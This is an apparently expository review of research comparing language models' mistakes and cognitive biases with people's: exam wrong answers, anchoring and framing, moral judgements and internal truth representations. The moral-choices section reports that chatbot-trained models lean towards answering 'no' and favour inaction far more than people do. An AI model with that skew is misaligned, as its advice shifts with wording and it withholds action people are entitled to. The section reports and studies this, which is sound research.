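### The students' commonest wrong answer

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, used 3,202 four-option questions from educational assessments in mathematics, biology, physics, social science, reading and the humanities. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5% of them answered correctly. The researchers tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and recorded which wrong options each model chose.

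The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, chose the students' most common wrong answer on 51.6% of the questions it missed. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, did so on 59.3%. The lowest rate for any model was 49.2%, well above the one third expected if models were equally likely to choose each of the three wrong options.

Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so a better comparison is how often students who miss a question choose the most common wrong answer. Liu and colleagues don't report this, but it can be estimated from another of their measures, which divides the share of students who chose the model's wrong answer by the share who chose the most common wrong answer. If 20% of students chose the model's answer and 30% chose the most common wrong one, the score is 0.67. Combined with the models' choices, the average scores imply that for every 100 students who chose the most common wrong answer,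 about 85 chose one of the other two wrong options. The most common wrong answer would then account for about 100 ÷ 185, or 54%, of the students' wrong answers.

This figure is rough because it averages over questions with very different options. Still, it is close to the models' 49% to 59%, so when the models missed a question, they chose the most common wrong answer about as often as a student who had also missed it. That is a lot of overlap, but it doesn't show that the models share the students' misconceptions.

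The match also depended on how the researchers obtained the model's answer. In the results above, the model was given all four options and chose a letter. In a second format, it was given only the question, and the researchers calculated the probability it assigned to the text of each option separately. Qwen2.5-72B then missed 1,323 questions instead of 435, and its rate of choosing the most common wrong answer fell from 59.3% to 42.6%. Across all the models, the second format gave rates of 39% to 44%. The lettered format is the fairer comparison because students see the options together. Still, a difference this large is a reason not to treat any single rate as a fixed property of a model.

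It is also unclear whether larger models make more human-like mistakes. The smallest model missed 1,781 questions. Qwen2.5-72B missed far fewer, and those may have had unusually tempting wrong options. Llama 3.1 70B, which is nearly as large, chose the most common wrong answer only 54.2% of the time.

In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a different result by asking models to imitate students. They used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a national US assessment and prompted each of ten open-weight models to answer as students at four skill levels. The simulated classes predicted fairly well which questions real students found hard. For most models and grades, the correlation with real students' accuracy was between 0.40 and 0.78, and a combination of three Gemma models reached 0.82 for the oldest students.

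The simulated classes were much worse at predicting which wrong answers students chose. Their most common wrong answer matched the real students' on about 31% to 47% of questions. Picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time, so the worst results were no better than guessing. Acquaye and colleagues give the chance rate as 25%, but that figure counts the right answer as a possible match.

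Models that were better at mathematics were often worse at simulating students. Llama 3.3 70B answered 92% of the questions correctly but simulated students relatively poorly, while Gemma 2 9B answered only 72% correctly and simulated them considerably better. Strong models seem to have trouble making a weak student's mistakes, even when asked to.

### What students find hard

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured both how well models predict which questions students will miss and whether the models miss those questions themselves. It tested 21 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, on questions from US medical licensing exams, Cambridge English reading tests and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. Each set of questions had difficulty ratings derived from real students' answers.

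When the researchers showed the models a question and its solution and asked how hard it was, the models' estimates had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the student data. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results, so averaging several models did not remove the error. A model's estimates also barely separated the questions it missed from those it got right, with an average score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

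Li and colleagues then treated the models like students taking the exams. They looked at which models missed each question to estimate how hard it was for the models, and compared this with how hard it was for people.

| Exam | Rank correlation between model and student difficulty | Hardest third for students: questions that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for students: questions that most models missed |
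|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The correlations in the first column are low, and the other two columns suggest why. On the medical exam, over 90% of the models solved most of the questions that students found hardest. With so few model errors, a strong correlation with the students' difficulty ranking was unlikely. There were almost no questions that students found easy and most models got wrong.

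On these exams, models correctly answered many of the questions that people got wrong, and their shared mistakes were mostly on questions that students found at least moderately difficult. The last column counts only questions that most models missed, so an individual model could still miss an easy question that the others solved.

Newer models seem to be particularly bad at recognising when a question will be hard for people. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. Of the 65 hard questions in their test set, GPT-4.1 labelled 28 as hard, GPT-5.4 labelled 3 and GPT-5 labelled none. GPT-5.4 labelled 37 of them as easy.

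This may have more to do with where the newer models set the cutoff between labels than with how they ranked the questions. At default settings, the rank correlation with the student data was 0.40 for GPT-5.4 and 0.46 for GPT-5, not far below GPT-4.1's 0.50. GPT-5's labels also became much more accurate when it was prompted to judge the questions as a weak student would. The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues share several researchers and seem to use some of the same questions, so their results are not independent.

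*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short written answers. The answers came from ten tasks, each with its own scoring guide. Hardy measured each task's difficulty by how closely human scorers agreed with one another, and found that difficulty had no detectable effect on how well the models agreed with the human scores. Some of the tasks on which people agreed most were among the hardest for the models.

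With only ten tasks, however, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so even a moderately strong relationship could go undetected. Hardy's comparison is also between whole tasks, so it can't show whether a person and a model misjudged the same child's answer. It is reasonable evidence that a developer shouldn't assume a model will grade well wherever people do, but weak evidence that human and model grading errors are unrelated.

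### Questions that people find easy

The exam results don't show whether models still make mistakes that people would rarely make. Google researchers built a test for such mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They started with questions that were easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong, and expanded them into 544 prompts in groups of four related versions. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

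In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and related versions. Given four chances, these five models could get an answer right in every group, so their remaining errors look more like lapses than a complete inability. A study that samples each model only once would record many of these lapses as stable differences from people, or miss them.

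About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that some of the strongest models still make such errors. It doesn't show how common the errors are in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for questions that models miss. This selection also makes human and model errors look more different than they would in a random sample. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual tasks that people find easy, argues that researchers should establish, independently of how models perform, what people can solve.

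*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested only three people, using 85 visual questions that included counting separate regions and tangled loops in an image. The people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models tested in July 2026, answered 9 questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 3. People made so few errors that nearly all of the models' failures had to be on questions that people got right. The six models also tended to succeed on different questions, so there was no common set of easy questions that a developer could rely on all of them to answer.

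### Whether a model errs, and which error it makes

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the number of joint errors can change without much change in the share in which both choose the same wrong answer. Better models make far fewer joint errors with people on exam questions, but that share seems to have changed much less.

The results from Liu and colleagues can be used to estimate how often a student and a model miss the same question, and how often they then choose the same wrong answer. Suppose a student answers 1,000 of their questions and gets the average number wrong, 395. If the student's errors and the model's are independent, the expected number of questions both get wrong is 395 times the model's error rate. When both are wrong, the chance that they chose the same answer is roughly the model's average popularity score times the 54% estimated above.

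| Model | Model errors per 1,000 questions | Expected joint errors | Expected identical errors | Identical share of joint errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 556 | 220 | 90 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 337 | 133 | 56 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 248 | 98 | 42 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 175 | 69 | 30 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 136 | 54 | 23 | 42% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the expected number of identical errors falls by about three quarters, while the share of joint errors that are identical hardly changes. These estimates assume that students and models err independently, which probably makes the number of joint errors too low. In the exams that Li and colleagues studied, models seem somewhat more likely to miss questions that students find hard. If students were wrong on 60% of the questions that Qwen2.5-72B missed, there would be about 82 joint errors and 34 identical ones, still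 far fewer than for the smallest model.

The same distinction explains how the simulated classes in the study by Acquaye and colleagues could track difficulty well but predict the wrong answers badly. It also explains why GPT-5.2, which avoided many of the errors people made, matched people less closely than gemma-4-12b on the two-option questions about cause and effect.

A stronger model is probably a better check on a person's exam answers mainly because it makes fewer errors. These estimates suggest that when both miss a question, they choose the same wrong answer about two times in five. No one seems to have repeated the comparison of wrong answers with the best models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether that rate still holds for the few exam questions they miss.

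## Anchoring, framing and other judgement biases

Unlike exam questions, many judgements can't be checked against an answer key. Examples include how much to spend on a failing project and how much risk to accept in an emergency. Psychologists study such judgements by asking two versions of a question that differ only in something that should not matter, such as the wording. If the answers shift, the irrelevant feature must have influenced them. This method can show that the same feature influences both people and models, but it can't count how often both get the same question wrong, because it doesn't show which of the answers was wrong.

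Much of the research on language models covers the following six biases.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Stay too close to a number they have just seen | A buyer values a house more highly after seeing an arbitrary high figure. |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently | An official prefers a sure option that "saves 200 of 600 people" but gambles when the same option means that "400 will die". |
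| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | A person refuses a coin toss that would win $110 or lose $100. |
| Escalation of commitment | Persist with a failing plan because they have already invested in it | A company keeps funding a hopeless software project because it has spent $5 million on it. |
| Availability | Judge events as more common if examples come to mind easily | A traveller overestimates the risk of flying after watching news of a crash. |
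| Confirmation bias | Favor information that fits what they already believe | A manager who distrusts a supplier notices only its late deliveries. |

### Four possible results

Suppose people value a house at $300,000 on average, but at $330,000 after seeing a high anchor. A model shown the same anchor might also raise its estimate by about $30,000, matching the human bias. It might raise it by $60,000, a stronger version of the same bias, or not change it at all. Or it might lower its estimate by $30,000, perhaps because training taught it to discount suspicious numbers and it overcorrects.

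A score that records only the size of the shift gives $30,000 for both the first result and the last. The direction also matters to anyone who combines a person's judgement with a model's. If both go up by $30,000, their average is $30,000 too high, but if the model's goes down by the same amount, the shifts cancel out.

Another measure is how often a model gives the answer that the human bias predicts. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) found such answers in 18% to 57% of cases across eight biases. A low figure could mean that the model is unbiased or that it is biased in the opposite direction.

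### Six biases in seven models

A signed score can distinguish all four results. Obada Kraishan used one in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026) to test whether longer reasoning reduces bias. Kraishan took 30 scenarios, five for each of the six biases, from the 30,000 tests that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues created for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2025). Each scenario describes a management decision in two versions, a control and a treatment that adds something like an anchor or a loss frame. The model chooses from 7 or 11 numbered options.

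Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models, one that reasons and one that does not. Each model answered each version ten times at every reasoning setting, for a total of 12,350 calls. The score for a scenario is

s = k × (average treatment answer − average control answer) ÷ (number of options − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. If a model's answers on an 11-option scale average 5.0 in the control version and 6.6 after a high anchor, s = 1.6 ÷ 10 = 0.16. If they average 3.4 instead, s = −0.16. Averaging these two scores gives 0 with the signs and 0.16 without them.

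| Bias | Average score | 95% interval | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | Human direction in all seven models |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | Opposite in all seven |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 | Opposite in all seven |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | Opposite in all seven |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | Opposite in all seven |
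| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 | Opposite in six |

Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, which here means the direction that earlier research predicts, because no people took part in the experiment. Four of the other five biases leaned the opposite way in every model, but only anchoring and framing were statistically significant after a correction for testing six biases. Each bias had five scenarios, so one or two unusual ones can change an average a lot, however many times each model answers them.

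The large negative score for loss aversion may not reflect a bias. Kraishan points out that a chooser who maximised expected value would produce the same pattern. But the score is supposed to compare two versions of a scenario that differ only in something irrelevant, so an unbiased chooser would score zero. If maximising expected value gives a strongly negative score, some of these scenarios seem to measure something other than bias.

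The reasoning models' scores were slightly larger in absolute value than those of their non-reasoning counterparts in all four model families. The average difference was 0.031, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so there is no reliable evidence that reasoning made the models more or less biased. But framing and loss aversion make up about 70% of the sum of the absolute values of the six averages in the table. If the loss-aversion scores partly reflect sound arithmetic, a model that reasons better could look more biased.

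In the anchoring tests, every model's answers moved towards the anchor, and more reasoning did not reliably weaken the effect. Asking the models to restate every number before answering lowered the anchoring score in all five scenarios, but the average drop was only 0.015, roughly a tenth of the effect, and could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

The models didn't reason for long. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model wrote more, about 1,300 to 1,600 on average, and often exceeded the lowest limit. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models that reason about a decision for much longer, as the strongest models of late 2026 can.

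### Framing in other experiments

A month later, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) found large framing effects in the same direction as in people. Six models, answering without reasoning, chose between a safe option that kept a third of something for certain and a gamble that would keep all or nothing. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time when the scenario described what would be saved, but only 38% of the time when it described what would be lost. Across the six models, this gap ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points.

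The conflict with Kraishan's result probably has more to do with the choice of scenarios than with reasoning. When Chandramouli and Gernand merely paraphrased their scenarios, the gap changed by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Reasoning doesn't explain the conflict, because Kraishan's models that answered directly also leaned the opposite way, and both studies included a Qwen3 model that answered directly.

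They also compared the models with 198 students. Students who read little or no extra information chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios, a gap of about 19 points. This looks much smaller than most of the models' gaps, but the students always saw the gain scenarios first, and the two sets of scenarios covered different topics, so it is hard to say whether these models had a stronger bias than people.

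Reading up to four cards about the two options before choosing helped some models but not others. GPT-4.1's gap between the two wordings fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. The reductions may overstate the benefit, because most cards gave reasons against the gamble and could have pushed a model towards the safe option under either wording.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on the same choices between gambles. Gain and loss framing had almost no effect on reasoning models, but it affected conversational models considerably more than it affected people. The reasoning models included GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that leaned in the opposite direction from people in Kraishan's scenarios.

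However, "framing" seems to mean something different here. Ge and colleagues' consistency formula gives a perfect score to a model that prefers one gamble under the gain frame and the other under the loss frame. That would make sense if the loss version turned each possible prize into a loss of the same size. But in the outbreak problem, the outcomes stay the same, so a consistent chooser gives the same answer twice. The two tests could easily give different results for the same model.

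Their broader comparison suggests that removing a bias can make a model less like people without making it more like them in other ways. The leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary agent that always maximises expected payoff, while people's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with that agent's. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the closest to people among the leading models, at 0.42. The researchers seem to have picked gambles on which people don't maximise expected payoff, so the difference would probably be smaller on ordinary decisions.

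### The same effect with different errors

*CogBattery*, the July 2026 comparison of 54 open-weight models with published human data, covers memory and attention more than judgement, but it breaks down many of the errors by type.

People and models both repeat lists of digits less accurately backward than forward. But the models correctly repeated 75% of nine-digit lists forward, compared with 33% for people. When repeating lists of only three digits backward, the models got 61% right and people got 96%. A person and one of these models would therefore fail on largely different lists.

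The Stroop effect is stronger in language models than in people. In the Stroop task, the participant sees a color word, such as "red", printed in a different color and has to name the ink color. The text version replaces the ink with a written label. When the word and color conflicted, people made mistakes on 7.5% of trials and the models on 44.5%. The models answered with the printed word on 37.6% of these trials and people on 4.2%. This was the most common mistake for both, making up about 84% of the models' errors and 56% of people's, but the models made it about nine times as often.

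The models showed a weaker false-memory effect than people. After studying a list of related words, people often "remember" a related word that was never on it. People accepted 77% of such words as having been on the list, while the models accepted 45%.

When people study the same word list repeatedly, they recall about 1.5 more words each time, whereas the models recalled slightly fewer. This is probably not a true reversal of the human pattern. The list stayed visible to the models throughout, so they didn't need to remember it, and they reproduced 13.5 of the 16 words on the first attempt, which left them little to learn.

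On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of the models were over one human standard deviation from the human average, and this distance did not shrink steadily with model size. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters came much closer to people on the Stroop task. But on a task that requires withholding a response, people responded on 21% of the trials where they should have withheld it, and none of these nine models ever did. Hou and colleagues did not test whether the models had seen any of the tasks in training.

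### Moral choices

The clearest evidence in 2025 that models can be more biased than people came from moral decisions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people on 22 dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work or whether to save water during a drought. People tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing, which is called omission bias. The models had a stronger omission bias than people, and the result held up in two more experiments with 474 and 491 people.

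The models were also more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant doing something or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant doing something, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

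Cheung and colleagues found another bias that people barely had. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change depending on whether the question was about acting or not acting. In everyday dilemmas adapted from an online forum, this change in wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. A comparison of versions of Llama 3.1 suggested that chatbot training caused both biases.

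*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows that asking each question both ways, once as "do you approve?" and once as "do you oppose?", can fail to catch a model's bias towards "no". Huang gave ten newer models 20 moral dilemmas and separated three possible causes of the bias: a preference for the word "yes" or "no", a preference for whichever option came first or last, and a preference for affirming or rejecting the proposal. Each preference is scored from −1 to 1.

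Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking scored −0.91 on the simple check, almost entirely because it preferred the word "no" (−0.70) and the option printed last (−0.21). It had no detectable preference for rejecting the proposal. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored −0.08, which was indistinguishable from zero. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varied what each letter stood for, Luna showed a preference of 0.42 for affirming the proposal. Affirming always uses the same word in a yes-or-no question, so opposite preferences for the word and the verdict can cancel out.

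More reasoning changed these preferences but did not generally remove them, though Claude Opus 5 had only small ones at its highest reasoning setting. A person checking Sonnet 4.5's answers could correct many of these mistakes, because people are much less sensitive to this kind of rewording. The person would be less help with omission bias, which people also have.

### Can famous puzzles explain the missing biases?

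Early studies of GPT-3 found several human-like biases, including framing, but some of the best-known errors nearly disappeared with ChatGPT. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) documented this change using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

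These puzzles are famous, so they and their solutions were probably in the models' training data. The researchers therefore used 150 new versions, such as one about a potato and a camera. They gave the same versions to 500 people and excluded 45 of them for using outside help.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer | Tempting answer as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | 89% |
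| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% | 84% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

GPT-3 mostly made the same errors as people, but made more of them. ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 made fewer errors, and most of them were of a different kind. ChatGPT with GPT-4 never gave the tempting wrong answer. Writing out a chain of thought explains only part of the improvement. When told to give the shortest possible answer, GPT-4 still got 88% right, although it gave the tempting wrong answer in 10% of cases.

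Memorised answers can't explain a model's success on puzzles with new objects and numbers, but the model could have learned the general method from the famous versions. Hagendorff and colleagues tested GPT-3 on puzzles like "if 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, how long do 4 people take to tailor 4?", where the answer is the time already given in the question. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after it saw only two solved examples. The researchers thought it likely that ChatGPT's training included enough similar puzzles to have the same effect.

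The researchers thought this explanation was less likely for a second test of 50 questions that contain a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills, and share no common method of solution. GPT-3 overlooked the false assumption in 72% of the questions and people in 64%. ChatGPT answered 74% correctly with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4. Familiarity with the puzzles could therefore explain much of the improvement on bat-and-ball problems, but probably not all of the change between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

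A problem's fame could also preserve a bias. Texts about the bat and the ball usually give the right answer, whereas texts about the outbreak problem mostly describe how people's choices change with the wording. A model that has learned from both might solve the first problem and imitate the human subjects in the second. After Chandramouli and Gernand let GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o read the information cards, nearly all of the remaining framing gap came from one scenario, an outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". The models chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of those runs, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. This scenario closely resembles the famous outbreak problem, but it was also the only one that mentioned deaths, and the researchers didn't test which of these mattered.

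*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) addresses this more directly by comparing textbook versions of classic experiments with invented ones that have the same structure. One effect appeared only when the model could tell which experiment it was in, another appeared either way, and a third appeared only when the experiment was labelled, but was then stronger with invented content. These differences make it hard to correct for familiarity across a whole set of biases. The absence of a bias is better evidence that a model avoids the human error if the bias stays absent when researchers change the story, the numbers and the structure of the problem.

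## Where shared errors come from

When a person and a model both accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, their answers don't show whether they did so for the same reason. The reason matters to a developer who wants a model to catch people's mistakes. Removing those mistakes from the training text should help if models copy errors from human writing, but it won't be enough if accurate text can produce the same errors.

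Lampinen and colleagues suggested two possible origins for the content effects they found. Models could be copying bad inferences that people make in the training text, or people and models could both have learned that believable conclusions are usually correct. Relying on belief helps people reach accurate conclusions in ordinary situations and helps models predict text that is mostly believable.

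Shared errors may also come from the people who judge a model's answers during training, or from the difficulty of the items. Developers first train a model to predict a large amount of text (pretraining), then train it further on example answers (instruction tuning) and on people's choices between answers. The people who make those choices, called raters, may reward errors that they would make themselves. If an item is hard, people and models may both miss it for unrelated reasons.

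| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Copying people's errors | The model repeats errors that are common in its training text, and makes fewer of them if the text contains fewer. |
| Learning the same regularities | The error appears even if nobody makes it in the training text, as long as valid arguments there usually have true conclusions. |
| Absorbing raters' preferences | The error is weak after pretraining and grows in later training, mostly where raters prefer the wrong answer. |
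| Sharing only the item's difficulty | People and models miss the same items, but their wrong answers match only by chance. |

More than one of these can be true. Copying and shared regularities are especially hard to tell apart because both take effect in pretraining.

### Truth and validity inside models

Each layer of a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues examined models' activations for signs of confusion between the validity of an argument and the truth of its conclusion.

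They had each model judge syllogisms and recorded its activations just before each verdict. At each layer, they averaged the activations for the arguments that the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and took the difference:

validity direction = average for "valid" − average for "invalid"

They sorted the arguments by the model's verdicts, whether or not they were correct, to learn what the model treated as valid. They then computed a plausibility direction the same way, using the model's judgements of whether single statements such as "Some dogs are cats" are true.

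Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose the activations contained only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for "valid" and (2, 1) for "invalid". The validity direction would be the difference, (3, 1). If the plausibility direction were (1, 3), the cosine similarity of the two directions would be (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) ÷ (√10 × √10) = 0.6.

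In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the actual similarity was 0.48 to 0.64. The validity direction's similarity to two controls was only −0.17 to 0.13. One control was for whether a request is harmless, and the other was for whether one term is a broader category than another. The category control used the same terms as the syllogisms, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result.

To test whether these two similar directions affect the model's answers, the researchers added the plausibility direction to the activations when the model was about to call an argument invalid, and subtracted it when the model was about to call one valid. In some of the later layers, this reversed a large share of the verdicts, so pushing these models towards "true" also pushes them towards "valid". The validity direction had a corresponding effect on judgements about whether statements were true.

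The two directions might partly reflect approval in general, since "true" and "valid" are both words of approval. The low similarity with harmlessness counts against this but doesn't rule it out.

Models with more similar directions for truth and validity also tended to have stronger content effects (CE). Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a CE about 0.06 higher. Chain of thought greatly reduced CE without significantly changing the similarity. The models still seem to associate truth with validity internally, but writing out the steps makes their verdicts depend less on that association. The researchers measured activations only immediately before the final verdict, so they could have missed a change earlier in the reasoning.

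They also tried to correct the confusion directly. They subtracted the average activations on questions about truth from the average on questions about validity, then multiplied the difference by 1.5. Adding the result at a single layer cut Qwen2.5-32B's CE from 0.348 to 0.072.

However, its average accuracy hardly changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the correction seems to have changed which problems the model got wrong more than how many. This could still help a developer, because errors that no longer follow belief should overlap less with people's. For Qwen3-14B, CE fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and the published accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% figure is identical to the one published for chain of thought, so it may be a mistake.

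These results are evidence that models and people share more than difficulty with the same items, since the models' errors depend on confusing validity with truth, which would also produce human-like belief bias. They don't show where the confusion came from. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that training text contains few valid arguments with false premises, which would let a model learn to associate validity with truth even if nobody ever wrote a bad argument. But learning from people's mistaken judgements could also produce the same two directions.

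*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives some support to the idea that regularities alone can be enough. In its simplified model, a truth direction forms because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so tracking whether the text has been true so far helps to predict what comes next. The theory predicts that this direction will make the correct answer less likely after a model has read several false statements. Altering the corresponding activations in real models did tend to make the correct answer more likely. The researchers present the simplified model as a proof of concept and doubt that real models work in exactly the same way.

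Directions of this kind also exist outside logic. *CogBias* (2026) found them for four families of bias in three models, with an average classification accuracy of 97.8%. But identifying a bias in a model's activations doesn't show which part of training caused it.

### The parts of a model that match people

Studdiford and Lupyan studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between words, to find out why models match people on everyday questions.

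In one question, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say where the painting is now (still north). Changing "north" to "south" changes the structure of the problem and the correct answer, while changing "painting" to "mountain" changes only the content. The researchers wrote three variants of each type for each question.

To test an attention head, the researchers ran the model on a changed question, saved that head's output, and inserted it while the model processed the original question. They measured how much this shifted the model's preference for the correct answer. They classed a head as structure-sensitive if it had more effect when the question's structure changed, and as content-sensitive if it had more effect when the content changed. Testing every head this way across many models would have taken too long, so they used an approximation that agreed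 closely with direct tests.

The content-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy better than the structure-sensitive ones. In gemma-4-12b, with at least six heads of each type, they explained 6 to 11 percentage points more of the variance. This difference shrank to 5 points or less after the researchers accounted for question type and simple word statistics.

The researchers then switched heads off by setting their outputs to zero. When they started with the most content-sensitive heads, the model's match with people fell quickly. Switching off structure-sensitive heads reduced the match less than switching off randomly chosen ones. The researchers found the same pattern across 15 models, and on questions that differed only in an object, such as coffee or stew.

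Switching off content-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate, so some of the drop in their match with people may reflect general damage. These heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage affects all the later ones, and the researchers don't seem to have compared them with random heads from the same layers. But the effect on the match was statistically much clearer than the effect on accuracy, so general damage probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

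The models resembled people mainly in how they responded to details that shouldn't affect the answer. If people and models shared only the difficulty of the underlying problem, the structure-sensitive heads should have mattered more. Copying and shared regularities remain possible causes. For example, people describe a city as north of someone more often than they describe a painting that way, and a model could learn this regularity from accurate text.

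The researchers could not look inside the models that did better than people. Their result therefore applies to models that still make many of these errors, and may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

### What models pick up from false text

Popular myths are the clearest examples of errors that models copy from people. *TruthfulQA* (2021) measured "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that models learn from human text. If many people write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model trained to predict their writing will tend to repeat the claim, even though the evidence doesn't support it.

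The large models of 2021 were much less truthful than people on these questions when they answered without being shown examples. According to the study, making models larger was unlikely to fix the problem. That claim was only about size, so we can't infer from it how often current models repeat myths after extensive later training.

Training a new model on altered text can show which text causes an error, which tests on a finished model can't do. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random mistakes. In another, they followed one false rule for each type of problem, much as a confused student might.

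Krestnikov measured how strongly a model favored the correct solution over all the possible wrong ones together:

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + the sum of P for every possible wrong solution)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one can be misleading. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and spreads the other half over 12 wrong ones. Each wrong solution gets about 4%, which makes the model seem strongly biased toward the truth, even though it is as likely to produce a wrong solution as the correct one.

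| | Random mistakes | One consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters | 54.5% to 56.8% | 49.3% to 50.7% |

The models partly filtered out random mistakes but did not favor correct solutions over ones that followed a consistent false rule. They preferred the correct solution in 48.8% of those comparisons, which is below half mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. One false rule of a different design was an exception. Against it, the models preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of comparisons, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. When a consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, they preferred it in 90%.

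Many human misconceptions are consistent in this sense, because a lot of people make the same mistake for the same reason. If these results apply to large models and ordinary text, models should learn people's common misconceptions more readily than their individual slips. This would be bad for supervision, because a second human supervisor is least likely to catch common misconceptions. But the models tested were tiny by current standards, and the false rules were artificial.

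A model can also share a person's false belief without making all the decisions that the person would base on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, training on the false documents raised the share of choices based on the false answer by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

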